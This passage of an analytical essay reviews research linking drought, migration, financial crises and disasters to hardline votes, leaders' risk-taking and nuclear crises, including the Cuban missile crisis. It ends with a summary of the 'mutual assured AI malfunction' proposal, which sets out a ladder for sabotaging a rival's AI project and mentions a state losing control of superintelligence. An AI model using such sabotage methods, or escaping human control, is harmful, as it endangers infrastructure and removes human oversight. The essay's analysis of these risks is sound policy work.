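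Abel, Brottrager and colleagues (2019), in *Climate, conflict and forced migration*, criticised Missirian and Schlenker on different grounds, for treating asylum applications as a sign of conflict without measuring conflict itself. Abel's team modelled the link from drought to conflict separately from the link from conflict to asylum applications, using data for 157 countries. Conflict raised the number of applications by between 95% and 146%, but drought helped to explain conflict only in 2010–2012. The effect of drought disappeared when they left out Western Asia and North Africa, where the Arab Spring uprisings were under way, and when they counted only conflicts with at least 25 deaths in battle. Drought seems to have mattered mainly in countries already in political turmoil.

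Climate stress can also keep people at home, because a family that loses its crop may lose the money it needed to leave. Abel and colleagues cite the economists Cattaneo and Peri, who found that higher temperatures increased emigration from middle-income countries but reduced it from poor ones. Other studies linked heat to more international migration from Uganda, less migration from Burkina Faso and Kenya, and no change in Nigeria or Senegal.

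Ricke and Khanna (2024) point out in *The Climate-Migration Nexus Introduces New Political Risks* that one bad year is rarely enough to make people leave for good. They think it could take four to ten years of drought or extreme rain. People with more money may stay too, since they can buy air conditioning or an irrigation system. If this pattern holds, the poorest countries might send more people abroad as they grow richer, even if the weather gets no worse.

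### Refugees and votes in Denmark, Greece and Austria

Refugees who can choose where to live tend to avoid hostile places, so comparing towns with many refugees to towns with few would understate any backlash. Researchers instead look for cases in which something other than local politics decided where refugees went.

Between 1986 and 1998 the Danish government spread refugees across all 275 municipalities, roughly in proportion to population, and gave local councils no say in how many came or when. *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes* (Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm, 2019) studied the effect on voting. Outside the largest towns, each extra percentage point of refugees in the population, or about 100 refugees in a typical municipality of just under 10,000 people, raised the vote for anti-immigration parties by 1.34 percentage points in parliamentary elections and 2.32 in municipal ones.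 These gains were large, since the parties averaged only 7.6% in parliamentary elections and 5.6% in municipal ones. The centre-right also gained, and the left lost. In the largest towns the effect was zero or slightly negative.

The parties also considered where refugees had settled when deciding where to stand in municipal elections. Some of the municipal gain may therefore have come from voters who had always wanted such a party but had never had a local candidate.

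Distance from the Turkish coast largely determined which Greek islands received refugees in 2015. More than 200,000 asylum seekers passed through Lesbos, which has about 80,000 residents, between May and September. Neighbouring Lemnos, a few miles further from the coast, received none. Between the January and September elections that year, the far-right party Golden Dawn gained about 2 percentage points more on islands that received refugees than on islands that did not. Its average vote share was 4.5%. Most refugees left the islands within 48 hours, so residents had little chance to get to know them. People registered to vote on the affected islands but living on the mainland hardly changed their votes, which suggests that seeing the arrivals made the difference.

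In the same year, large numbers of refugees passed through Upper Austrian towns on the German border within hours, while other towns in the state housed asylum seekers for longer. Steinmayr (2021), in *Contact versus Exposure*, found that transit raised the far-right vote by about 1.5 percentage points, while hosting lowered it by about 4 points. Because towns with existing buildings large enough to house groups were more likely to host, he used the location of those buildings to avoid simply comparing welcoming towns with hostile ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Contact Matters*, estimated a rise of 2.7 points and a fall of 3.45, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

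### Why contact and exposure differ

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice if they meet as equals, share goals, cooperate and have the authorities' support. Upper Austria's host towns met some of these conditions. Officials and charities arranged for residents and refugees to meet. Refugees lived in organised accommodation and couldn't yet work, so they didn't compete with residents for homes or jobs, and the state paid for their support. People in the border towns, by contrast, saw only crowds passing through in chaotic conditions.

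Refugees also stayed in Denmark, but voters outside the largest towns still moved to the right. Dustmann et al. found that people in cities were more likely to have immigrants as friends or colleagues, while people in smaller places were more likely to encounter refugees as neighbours they hadn't chosen. Merely living near refugees may therefore have the same effect as watching them pass through.

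The Danish backlash was larger where crime had been higher and where earlier immigrants relied more on welfare. It was smaller where more people paid a voluntary church tax, which Dustmann and colleagues treat as a sign of altruism. But these differences could not explain why the largest towns reacted so differently from the rest.

These results suggest that a government can reduce the backlash through how it receives people. That is hard to do when hundreds of thousands arrive within a few months, which is also when a backlash is most likely to matter.

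### From local votes to national power

A rough calculation joins the two halves of the argument. Suppose the EU admitted all of the 98,000 extra applicants a year whom Missirian and Schlenker predict under moderate emissions, and its population stayed at about 450 million. Over four years, the extra refugees would amount to 0.087% of the population. If voters everywhere reacted like those in Denmark's smaller municipalities, anti-immigration parties would gain

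$$0.087 \times 1.34 \approx 0.12 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If very high emissions led to the predicted 660,000 extra applicants a year, the gain would be about 0.8 points. Either shift could decide a very close election, but would be too small to change most others.

However, this calculation leaves out what may be the largest effect. People throughout Upper Austria saw the same news and heard the same speeches in 2015, so a comparison between towns can't detect a reaction they all shared. The far-right Freedom Party doubled its share of the vote in that year's state election, including in places that no refugee had reached. Steinmayr concluded that if the refugee crisis caused the rise, it probably did so mainly through social media and political rhetoric. Such a national reaction may depend more on a sudden, visible crisis than on the average number of arrivals.

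Ricke and Khanna say that fears about migration were instrumental in the rise of right-wing populism in Europe, and that the wish to control borders decided the Brexit referendum. They may be right, but their commentary doesn't test these claims or show that climate change caused much of the migration voters feared.

Arrivals can also hurt a hardliner who is already in office. Hungary had a right-wing government when refugees crossed the country in 2015. *No Country for Asylum Seekers?* reports that places on their route voted more heavily against refugees in a referendum the following year. In later elections, the far-right opposition gained votes in those places and the governing party lost votes.

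### Hardship and the appeal of dominant leaders

Psychologists distinguish leaders who rise through dominance (force and intimidation) from those who rise through prestige (competence that others admire). In *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader*, Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) argued that economic uncertainty makes people feel they have lost control of their lives, and that supporting a dominant leader is a way to regain it. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, participants rated Donald Trump as more dominant than Hillary Clinton, and those who lived in areas with more poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to prefer him.

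They then examined about 138,000 survey responses from 69 countries. Rising unemployment went with more support for "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". It also went with a weaker sense of personal control, they wrote in Scientific American. On this theory, the cause of unemployment shouldn't matter, so job losses from AI could have the same effect as job losses from drought.

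Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, used much of the same data but reached a different conclusion. Economic uncertainty predicted support for prestigious leaders as well as dominant ones, and political ideology was a better predictor of the choice between Trump and Clinton. People also tended to see leaders who shared their ideology as prestigious and those who opposed it as dominant, so many of Trump's supporters may not have thought they were choosing a dominant leader. Jiménez and colleagues allow that both explanations could be partly right. Ideology might determine who is open to a right-wing populist, while a crisis makes more people willing to listen to one.

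In *From Reading to Following*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's preferences for leaders shift with local conditions. They say that people in modern societies generally prefer prestigious leaders, but that signs of dominance gain support when conditions are unpredictable or threatening. Dominant leaders could then become more popular while still being less popular than prestigious ones.

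### After a banking crisis

Election results are better evidence than survey answers, because people may tell a researcher they want a strong leader and then vote for a moderate. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced democracies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a banking crisis, far-right votes rose by about a third on average, enough to take a party from 9% to 12%. The far left did not gain as much. Governments lost votes, parliaments split among more parties, and street protests more than doubled. Most of these effects faded within ten years.

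Other economic downturns, even severe ones, had weaker political effects. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may see a banking crisis as the result of bad policy and favouritism, but excuse a government for a slump that began with a war or an oil shock. If so, voters might excuse a drought too. Climate damage would then help the far right mainly when it set off a financial crisis, as Homer-Dixon and colleagues think the oil shock did in 2008, or when voters blamed the government for failing to prepare.

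### Storms and emergency powers

A disaster can also strengthen a leader who is already in office. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, compared island countries with and without major storms between 1950 and 2020. Islands suit this comparison because a storm can hit most of a small country at once, and nobody can predict its strength or timing far in advance. Storms lowered a standard measure of democracy by 4.25% the following year.

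Rahman and colleagues explain the decline as a kind of bargain. A government that neglects the victims may face a revolt, so it provides relief, and people who need the relief tolerate new restrictions. In 1930 a hurricane killed 2,000 people in Santo Domingo less than four weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic. He organised relief quickly but also imposed martial law and kept it in force until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

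Rahman and colleagues found no such effect in the average coastal or landlocked country, and they say Hurricane Katrina had no significant effect on politics in the United States as a whole. They also ruled out elections and coups as the reason the storms made governments more repressive, and there is no sign that the storms did so by bringing new hardliners to power.

Disasters can weaken rulers too. Brückner and Ciccone found that poor rains led to more democracy. One explanation is that people with less to lose are readier to rebel, so rulers make concessions. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies in which voters punished leaders for droughts, floods and even shark attacks. After a disaster, voters could remove a reckless president as easily as a careful one.

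The effect may depend on how well a government can respond. Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2024), in *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience*, a working paper from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), find that the combined effects of climate change reduce the quality of democracy. As disasters and weather shocks do more damage, unrest grows and governments respond with repression. According to IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, repeated natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times as likely, which would raise a 4% chance to 6%. The risk is greatest where the state can do little about public grievances, and the main cause of backsliding is emergency measures that are hard to reverse.

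Natural hazards can also disrupt elections directly. An April 2026 report by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, found that they affected at least 94 elections in 52 countries between 2006 and 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change an 'increasing threat to democracy', study finds* (2026). The count doesn't show whether any of these disruptions changed who won.

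### Hardline at home, reckless abroad

A hardliner on immigration isn't necessarily reckless about war, and voters who want fewer refugees may not want to fight anyone. Denmark granted asylum to only 860 people in 2024, according to Noema's *Inside Denmark's Hardline Immigration Experiment*, and its supposedly centre-left government promised even stricter rules. Opposition to immigration changed a mainstream party's policy without making Denmark a military threat.

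The survey question about strong leaders is more relevant to nuclear danger, because a leader who can ignore parliament has one less restraint on a bad decision. But people who want fewer restraints on a leader may not want that leader to take risks abroad. Fear of a foreign enemy may bring aggressive leaders to power more directly. Jiménez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred candidates with more dominant faces in wartime and less dominant ones in peacetime.

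Hardliners who want no war could still raise the other two risks by abandoning climate agreements or rules on AI.

The clearest evidence that migration and insecurity help hardline leaders win power comes from countries with little power over the largest dangers. Denmark, Greece, Austria, Hungary and storm-prone islands such as Haiti and Fiji have no nuclear weapons of their own and don't lead in AI. China and North Korea don't choose their leaders in competitive national elections, and Russian voters have had little real choice for years. Among nuclear-armed states, a voter backlash is therefore most relevant to the United States, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel.

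The United States matters most because it has many of the leading AI companies as well as nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about whether hardship leads Americans to favor dominant leaders, and Hurricane Katrina suggests that a single storm is too small to change national politics there. A financial crisis is a more plausible cause of such a change. The 2008 crash hit the United States, Britain and France, and Funke and colleagues found that the far right made especially large gains after it across their sample. In India and Pakistan, climate stress could affect voters through harvests and food prices, even if no refugees cross a border.

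### What close elections could show

Researchers could first measure the national reaction that comparisons between towns miss. Refugee routes can change abruptly, as they did in October 2015, when Hungary closed its border with Croatia and nearly ended arrivals into Hungary. Polls from before and after such changes would show whether hardline parties gained more support in countries where arrivals rose than in countries where arrivals fell. If support rose equally in both, news coverage and party campaigns would explain the rise better than the arrivals themselves.

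Researchers could isolate climate's effect by using droughts and heatwaves in the countries people leave to predict how many will arrive elsewhere, then testing whether those predicted arrivals change votes. They would have to include droughts that left people unable to migrate, because studying only migration crises would exaggerate climate's effect.

Researchers could test whether hardliners are reckless abroad by comparing countries where a hardliner narrowly won an election with countries where one narrowly lost. Chance plays a large part in very close elections, so the two groups should on average be similar in other ways. Researchers could then measure how often each group made military threats, entered armed disputes or left arms agreements over the following years. Few nuclear-armed states have had such elections, so most of the evidence would have to come from other democracies.

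If hardliners who won narrowly proved no more aggressive than the moderates who won elsewhere, migration might still lead to harsher asylum laws, but it would add little to the risk of war. If they proved much more aggressive, even a shift of a tenth of a percentage point in the vote could be dangerous in a close American or French election.

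## Do leaders under pressure take larger risks?

Hardship may push a cautious leader who is already in office into a gamble, so it can make war more likely even without bringing a hardliner to power. Psychologists explain such gambles by how people react to losses, while political scientists more often explain them by what a failing leader personally stands to lose.

### Why people gamble to avoid a loss

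In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students and academics to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92% of people chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000 over a gamble worth 3,200 on average.

Part of their explanation is that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of a loss equals its square root. A government that is losing a war can give up 100 square miles now, or fight on with an even chance of losing nothing or losing 250. The pain of settling is √100, or 10. The expected pain of fighting is

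$$0.5 \times \sqrt{250} \approx 7.9,$$

so the government fights, although it will lose 125 square miles on average. If the government were winning and had to choose between gaining 100 square miles for certain and an even chance of 250, the same curve would lead it to take the certain gain.

The government in this example is desperate rather than reckless, because it gambles only when it is losing. But people judge gains and losses from a reference point, which may be what they have now or what they think they should have. A ruler who still regards a lost province as his own may see invading it as a way to avoid a loss. This makes the theory hard to test on historical decisions, because a historian who already knows that a leader gambled can nearly always find something the leader feared losing.

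### Why a failing leader may want a bad war

Gambling for resurrection doesn't require any bias in how people see losses. The idea comes from *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994), which starts from the fact that a head of government usually knows much more than the public about a foreign intervention. The public therefore can't easily make sure that the leader acts as it wants.

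Suppose a war has a 20% chance of victory. Victory would be worth 50 points to the country, defeat would cost it 50, and peace is worth nothing either way. On average the war would cost the country 30 points, so it should stay at peace. Its president, however, is unpopular and has only a 10% chance of keeping office if nothing changes. Victory would raise that to 90%, and defeat would reduce it to zero. If he fights, his chance of survival is

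$$0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18,$$

or 18%, nearly twice what peace offers. A popular president with an 80% chance of keeping office would reduce it to 18% by starting the same war. The unpopular president is more dangerous because he was probably going to lose office anyway, so defeat costs him little.

The idea that leaders under pressure take larger risks is a modern version of an older one, diversionary war, in which leaders pick fights abroad to escape trouble at home. Earlier writers thought a foreign enemy could serve as a scapegoat or make people rally around their leader. The evidence has been disappointing. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) quotes the political scientist Patrick James's complaint that "seldom has so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice". It reports one study in which British governments behaved more aggressively when support for the prime minister's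 party was low, and another that found no significant link between American presidents' popularity and their use of force.

### Insecure leaders started fewer crises

Most of the older studies compared countries, although the theory is about leaders. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), collected data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, with a separate entry for each year that each leader held office. In 1953, for example, the United States has one entry for Truman and another for Eisenhower. Each entry records whether the leader lost office and whether he or she started an international crisis by threatening or using force.

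A leader who is about to lose office may start a crisis, but a crisis may also cause a leader to lose office. To account for both possibilities, Chiozza and Goemans first used facts about each leader and country to separately estimate the leader's risk of losing office in a given year and chance of starting a crisis. They then tested whether leaders with a higher estimated risk of losing office started more crises, and whether leaders with a higher estimated chance of starting a crisis were more likely to lose office.

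This method works only if some facts affect one outcome without directly affecting the other. For the risk of losing office, the study used the leader's age and how long leaders of that country usually last. For crises, it used facts such as the number of neighbouring states. A country with many neighbours has more chances for a quarrel, but having many neighbours is not itself a reason to remove a leader.

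They found that the more likely leaders were to lose office, the less likely they were to start a crisis, which is the opposite of what diversionary theories imply. The percentages below are the estimated chances that a leader would start a crisis in a given year.

| Type of government | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
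| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Collapsed or in transition | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Chiozza and Goemans found that secure leaders were about three times as likely to start a crisis as insecure ones. Democratic leaders started about half as many crises as autocrats overall, but most of that gap disappeared when both faced the same risk of losing office. They concluded that democracies are more peaceful largely because their leaders are easier to remove.

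They also found no sign that people rally around a leader when a crisis looks likely, and leaders in that position were more likely to lose office. A democratic leader's chance of losing office was 17% in a year of peace, 9% after a victory and about 15% after a defeat. On those figures, war looks like a good gamble for a leader in trouble, so it is puzzling that so few tried it. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, since the same two researchers later found that victory did not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office.

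The results on economic growth are the most relevant to a country hit by failed harvests or mass unemployment. A slump made leaders more likely to lose office, which in turn made them less likely to start a crisis. Among leaders equally secure in office, slower growth was associated with more crises, although the evidence was weaker. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so hard times made little overall difference in this sample.

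Chiozza and Goemans may have mistaken the effect of political restraints for the effect of insecurity, because countries that replace their leaders often may also have parliaments and parties that restrain leaders from fighting. They assumed that the usual length of a leader's time in office has no direct connection with war, but they acknowledge that it may reflect a country's institutions more generally. When they changed another assumption, about the effects of past conflicts, the estimated effect of insecurity fell by half but remained clear.

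Foreign governments may also avoid provoking a leader who looks desperate, which would give him fewer opportunities to fight even if he wanted to. Goemans mentions this explanation but calls the evidence for it mixed.

### When losing office means prison or death

Chiozza and Goemans had counted an election defeat and a coup as the same event, but Goemans showed in a 2008 paper that leaders' fates differed sharply depending on how they lost office. About 8% of those who left by the normal rules then suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those removed by force.

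Suppose the unpopular president in the earlier example values staying in office at 100, a comfortable retirement at 60 and prison at zero. Peace gives him a 10% chance of keeping office and a 90% chance of retirement, which is worth 64. If he starts the war and is defeated, he loses office, and there is a 50% chance that an angry army or public will imprison him; otherwise he retires. The war is therefore worth only about 43 to him, so he stays at peace. For a dictator who faces the same odds of keeping office but expects prison whenever he loses it, peace is worth 10 and war is worth 18, so he fights.

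In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans (2011) argue that leaders who expect a coup or revolution have more to gain from war, and less to lose, than leaders who expect to leave office through elections. They tested this argument on more than eighty years of international conflict and on the history of Central America, and found that a high risk of forcible removal made leaders more likely to start a conflict. Their earlier finding that insecurity makes leaders more peaceful therefore seems to apply to leaders who can expect to retire safely.

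War can also protect a ruler from his own army. In 1978 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, began to purge his inner circle while the economy was collapsing. After his vice-president was hurt in a suspicious car accident, army units loyal to the vice-president rebelled, and the survivors fled into Tanzania. Amin sent his soldiers after them. When Tanzanian troops retook the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanians had fought. They concluded that Amin's forces had executed these men for mutiny and left them there to look like battle casualties. Goemans cites the case as an example of a leader using war to deal with an internal threat. The gamble failed, because Tanzania's army went on to capture Uganda's capital and Amin fled in April 1979.

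Fear of punishment can also make leaders continue a war they are losing. In earlier research on the First World War, Goemans argued that German and Russian leaders realized they were losing but fought on because they feared what would happen to them after a defeat. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric argues that leaders responsible for atrocities in civil wars now fight longer because international courts have made exile less safe, although the same courts may deter some leaders from committing atrocities at all.

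Leaders who fear coups tend to differ from elected leaders in other ways. Many of them took power by force and govern violent countries with weak courts. Statistical comparisons therefore can't fully separate the effects of a desperate situation from the effects of the kind of person who ends up in it.

### Personalist rulers and former rebels

Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. A researcher could attribute both invasions to his fear of being overthrown, his personality, or a government in which hardly anyone dared to contradict him.

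*Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, compares dictatorships in the second half of the twentieth century. In a personalist regime, one person makes the main decisions and controls the army, the party and the security services, whereas in other dictatorships senior officials can remove the leader. Weeks found that personalist rulers were more likely to start military disputes, while civilian dictatorships in which party officials could punish the leader were about as peaceful as democracies. Military juntas were also more aggressive than democracies, which she attributes to officers' greater readiness to see force as necessary.

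Weeks argues that personalist rulers take more risks partly because they are less likely to lose office after a defeat. This can be reconciled with the evidence that rulers who fear a coup start more wars, because a ruler can be safe from a vote of his colleagues and still worry about assassination. If nobody can overrule him while he is in power, and only violence can remove him, he is free to take risks and has a reason to.

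A leader's earlier life may matter too. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis compared the backgrounds of more than 2,000 leaders since 1875. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts. Soldiers may learn from combat how destructive war is, and rebels who win may conclude that large risks are worth taking. Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz found in *When Leaders Matter* (2015) that former rebels were also more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest that people who have fought for their country's independence put a high value on protecting it and are less willing to rely on allies.

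In *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, Van Orden (2018) argues that leaders' ideas about their nation help explain why states start more disputes after a revolution. Other researchers point to changes in the country's institutions or to the high risk tolerance of people who join revolutions. In Van Orden's account, fear of a hated enemy makes a leader exaggerate threats and feel that he must act quickly, while national pride makes him overestimate his power and control over events. Van Orden found strong support for this in Saddam Hussein's two invasions, but only mixed support in North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and Fidel Castro's acceptance of Soviet missiles in 1962.

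Research on leaders' backgrounds shows that some were probably more willing to take risks before any crisis began, but it's weaker evidence on why. A former rebel often governs a country with hostile neighbours and a recent war, which would make conflict more likely under any leader. Researchers can compare similar countries, but they can't assign leaders at random, so they can't fully separate the effect of a leader's background from the effect of the country's circumstances.

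### Stress, lack of sleep and student volunteers

Experiments on stress avoid that problem because researchers decide at random who is put under pressure. A volunteer might have to give a speech to unfriendly judges or keep a hand in ice water, then choose between gambles. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016), by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, pooled the results of many such experiments. On average, stressed people took slightly more risks and made slightly worse decisions.

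The effect of stress may depend on whether people think they are winning or losing. In *Acute Stress Modulates Risk Taking in Financial Decision Making* (2009), Anthony Porcelli and Mauricio Delgado used the ice-water method. Stress made people more cautious when choosing between gains and more willing to gamble when choosing between losses, which exaggerated the pattern Kahneman and Tversky had found.

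In *Sleep Deprivation Biases the Neural Mechanisms Underlying Economic Preferences* (2011), Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues found that volunteers kept awake overnight paid more attention to increasing their gains and less to limiting their losses. In a military crisis, an exhausted adviser might similarly pay too much attention to what an attack could achieve.

These experiments involve small sums, short periods and mostly young volunteers. A president has years of experience, a staff and much more to lose. Politicians may stay calmer than these volunteers, since people who handle pressure badly are less likely to reach high office. They may also be overconfident because their past risks succeeded.

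Lior Sheffer and colleagues addressed part of this doubt in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018) by giving decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several common errors. The wording of a problem strongly affected how much risk they accepted, and they were more inclined than citizens to continue with a failing policy that had already cost a lot. So there is little reason to think politicians are immune to the pattern described by prospect theory. But none of them was ordering an attack, and they had no intelligence reports or generals to consult. The experiments are good evidence that pressure can distort judgement, but they can't show how often it would lead a national leader to start a war.

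### How leaders respond to accidents in a nuclear crisis

The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear rivals to two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the more frightened climber may give way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can make such a threat by sending ships or putting forces on alert, which increases the risk of a war that neither side wants.

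In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott argue that the danger comes from leaders overreacting to accidents, leaders losing control of their emotions, and subordinates or allies acting without permission. The other side may mistake an unauthorised attack for a deliberate one. Many earlier writers treated the risk as coming from accidents beyond anyone's control. Pauly and McDermott point out that a false alarm or a collision doesn't normally start a nuclear war by itself, because someone still has to decide how to respond, and may be angry, humiliated or afraid when doing so.

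Pauly and McDermott also argue that people differ greatly in how well they control their emotions, so no government can be sure how an opposing leader will react. This uncertainty makes nuclear threats frightening even when carrying them out would be suicidal. Waltz thought the fear of losing their cities would make very different leaders similarly cautious, but Pauly and McDermott think fear can make a leader cautious or reckless, depending on the person. They explain how a rational policy could end in an irrational war, but they don't estimate how often leaders would lose control. The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case for examining that question.

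### What pressure did in the Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in long-range missiles, American missiles in Turkey could reach Soviet territory, and Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba, a new Soviet ally. The decision fits prospect theory fairly well, since it was a large gamble by a leader who thought his position was getting worse. It also fits the simpler explanation that he thought the Americans wouldn't notice the missiles until they were ready, and expected to gain a great deal once they were.

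On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He initially favoured an air strike, and his military chiefs continued to recommend one. But the discovery was still secret, so he had six days to discuss it before speaking publicly, and by then he had chosen a naval blockade. If he had been forced to decide on the first day, he might well have bombed the sites.

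The pressure was greatest on Saturday 27 October. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the air force should attack any site that shot down an American plane, but Kennedy did not order the attack. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if the agreement stayed secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba, in return for a public American promise not to invade the island.

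Both leaders became more cautious as the danger grew, and Khrushchev chose to accept a humiliating loss. Prospect theory can explain this retreat as well as his earlier gamble, so the case does little to confirm or refute the theory. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people often give too much weight to a small chance of disaster, which is one reason they buy insurance. Even without that tendency, a possible loss can be so large that people will accept a smaller, certain loss to avoid it. In the earlier example, where pain equals the square root of the loss, a leader would accept a certain loss of 100 (a pain of 10) to avoid a 5% chance of losing 100,000 (an expected pain of about 16).

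The Cuban missile crisis is a slightly better test of gambling for resurrection. Kennedy faced congressional elections in November, but they couldn't remove him from office. Khrushchev had little reason to think a coup was coming that month. His colleagues did remove him two years later, partly because of Cuba, and he lived in retirement until his death. Neither man was in the position of a ruler who expects to lose everything, and neither gambled as such a ruler might.

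During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Castro feared violent removal. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in 1961 and had tried to have him killed, and by 26 October he expected another attack within days. He wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, the Soviet Union should not allow them to strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev understood this as a request for a nuclear first strike and rejected it. Castro feared violent removal more than Kennedy or Khrushchev did, and he took the most extreme position of the three. Chiozza and Goemans would expect this, but Castro was also a former rebel who had won power against very long odds. Van Orden would emphasise his pride and his hatred of the United States. One case is not enough to tell which of these mattered most.

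Some of the people under the greatest strain during the Cuban missile crisis were the crew of a Soviet submarine, B-59, rather than national leaders. American ships dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew was exhausted, and the air on board was foul and extremely hot. According to one officer, the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo prepared, before others, including the senior officer Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other crew members remembered it differently, and historians still dispute how close he came to firing. If that officer's account is right, stress and fatigue distorted the captain's judgement, and the men with him kept him from acting on it.

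### When pressure is most likely to lead to a gamble

The best statistical evidence links risk-taking to the danger of being forcibly removed. A leader who expects to be killed or imprisoned has a reason to take risks that an unpopular prime minister lacks. The evidence on personalist regimes suggests that leaders are more dangerous when nobody can refuse their orders. Leaders also seem more likely to gamble while a catastrophe still looks remote, as it did when Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and less likely when they can retreat without complete humiliation. The evidence for these last two conditions comes mostly from the Cuban case and the experiments.

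If this is right, a slump or a failed harvest is more dangerous in some nuclear-armed states than in others. Leaders in Washington, London, Paris and New Delhi usually expect to retire safely, so unpopularity may make them more careful about war. An American president who expected to be prosecuted after leaving office might be less careful. In North Korea, Russia and Pakistan, a severe domestic crisis is more likely to make leaders fear being violently overthrown. Even there, leaders have backed down. In July 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw his forces from Kargil, knowing that the army might blame him. The army overthrew him in October, and he was imprisoned and then exiled. A future Pakistani leader could conclude from his fate that backing down is also dangerous.

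As with drought, researchers have too few cases from nuclear-armed states to settle the question directly. In the data that Chiozza and Goemans used, a leader had about a 1% chance each year of starting a crisis. If the threat of a coup doubled that to 2%, researchers would need roughly 2,300 years of data on leaders who faced the threat, and as many on leaders who didn't, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The nine nuclear-armed states have had the weapons for a combined total of only about 500 years.

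Researchers could learn more from events in which chance decided how much danger a leader faced, such as an assassin's bullet missing by inches or a coup failing because a message arrived late. They could compare how often the surviving leaders threatened their neighbours before and after the event, and whether similar leaders who faced no attack changed in the same way. They would need to include states without nuclear weapons to have enough cases. They could also study leaders who received a credible offer of safe exile during a conflict. If those leaders stopped fighting sooner than others who were losing just as badly, the lack of an exit was probably one reason they had kept fighting.

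Crisis simulations with former ministers and officers would help to separate the effect of a leader's character from the effect of the situation. Researchers could give everyone the same confrontation, but tell half the participants that backing down would lead to retirement and the other half that it would lead to prison. If the threat of prison made most participants more willing to escalate, desperation would be a danger under almost any leader. If it changed the choices of only the few who had taken the largest risks in earlier rounds, it would matter more who was in office.

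## Does AI add to nuclear danger and to the pressure on leaders?

A leader who is secure at home can still become desperate out of fear of what a rival is building, and advanced AI could create that fear. AI could also expose nuclear forces that states protect by hiding them, rush decisions about whether to use them, and cause enough trouble at home to weaken a government. The evidence differs for each danger, and AI might also make some crises easier to manage.

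### Attacking a rival's AI project

The best-known argument that AI could provoke an attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the executive who now leads AI at Meta. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built and controlled such a system might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Both possibilities would give rivals a reason to stop the project before it was finished.

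Leaders have considered this kind of attack before and have sometimes held back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

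Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government would start by spying on a rival's project, then use hackers or insiders to spoil the training of its AI. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten other targets. Knowing this, no government would try to race ahead. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think hiding from sabotage is impractical, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers and insiders could still reach it.

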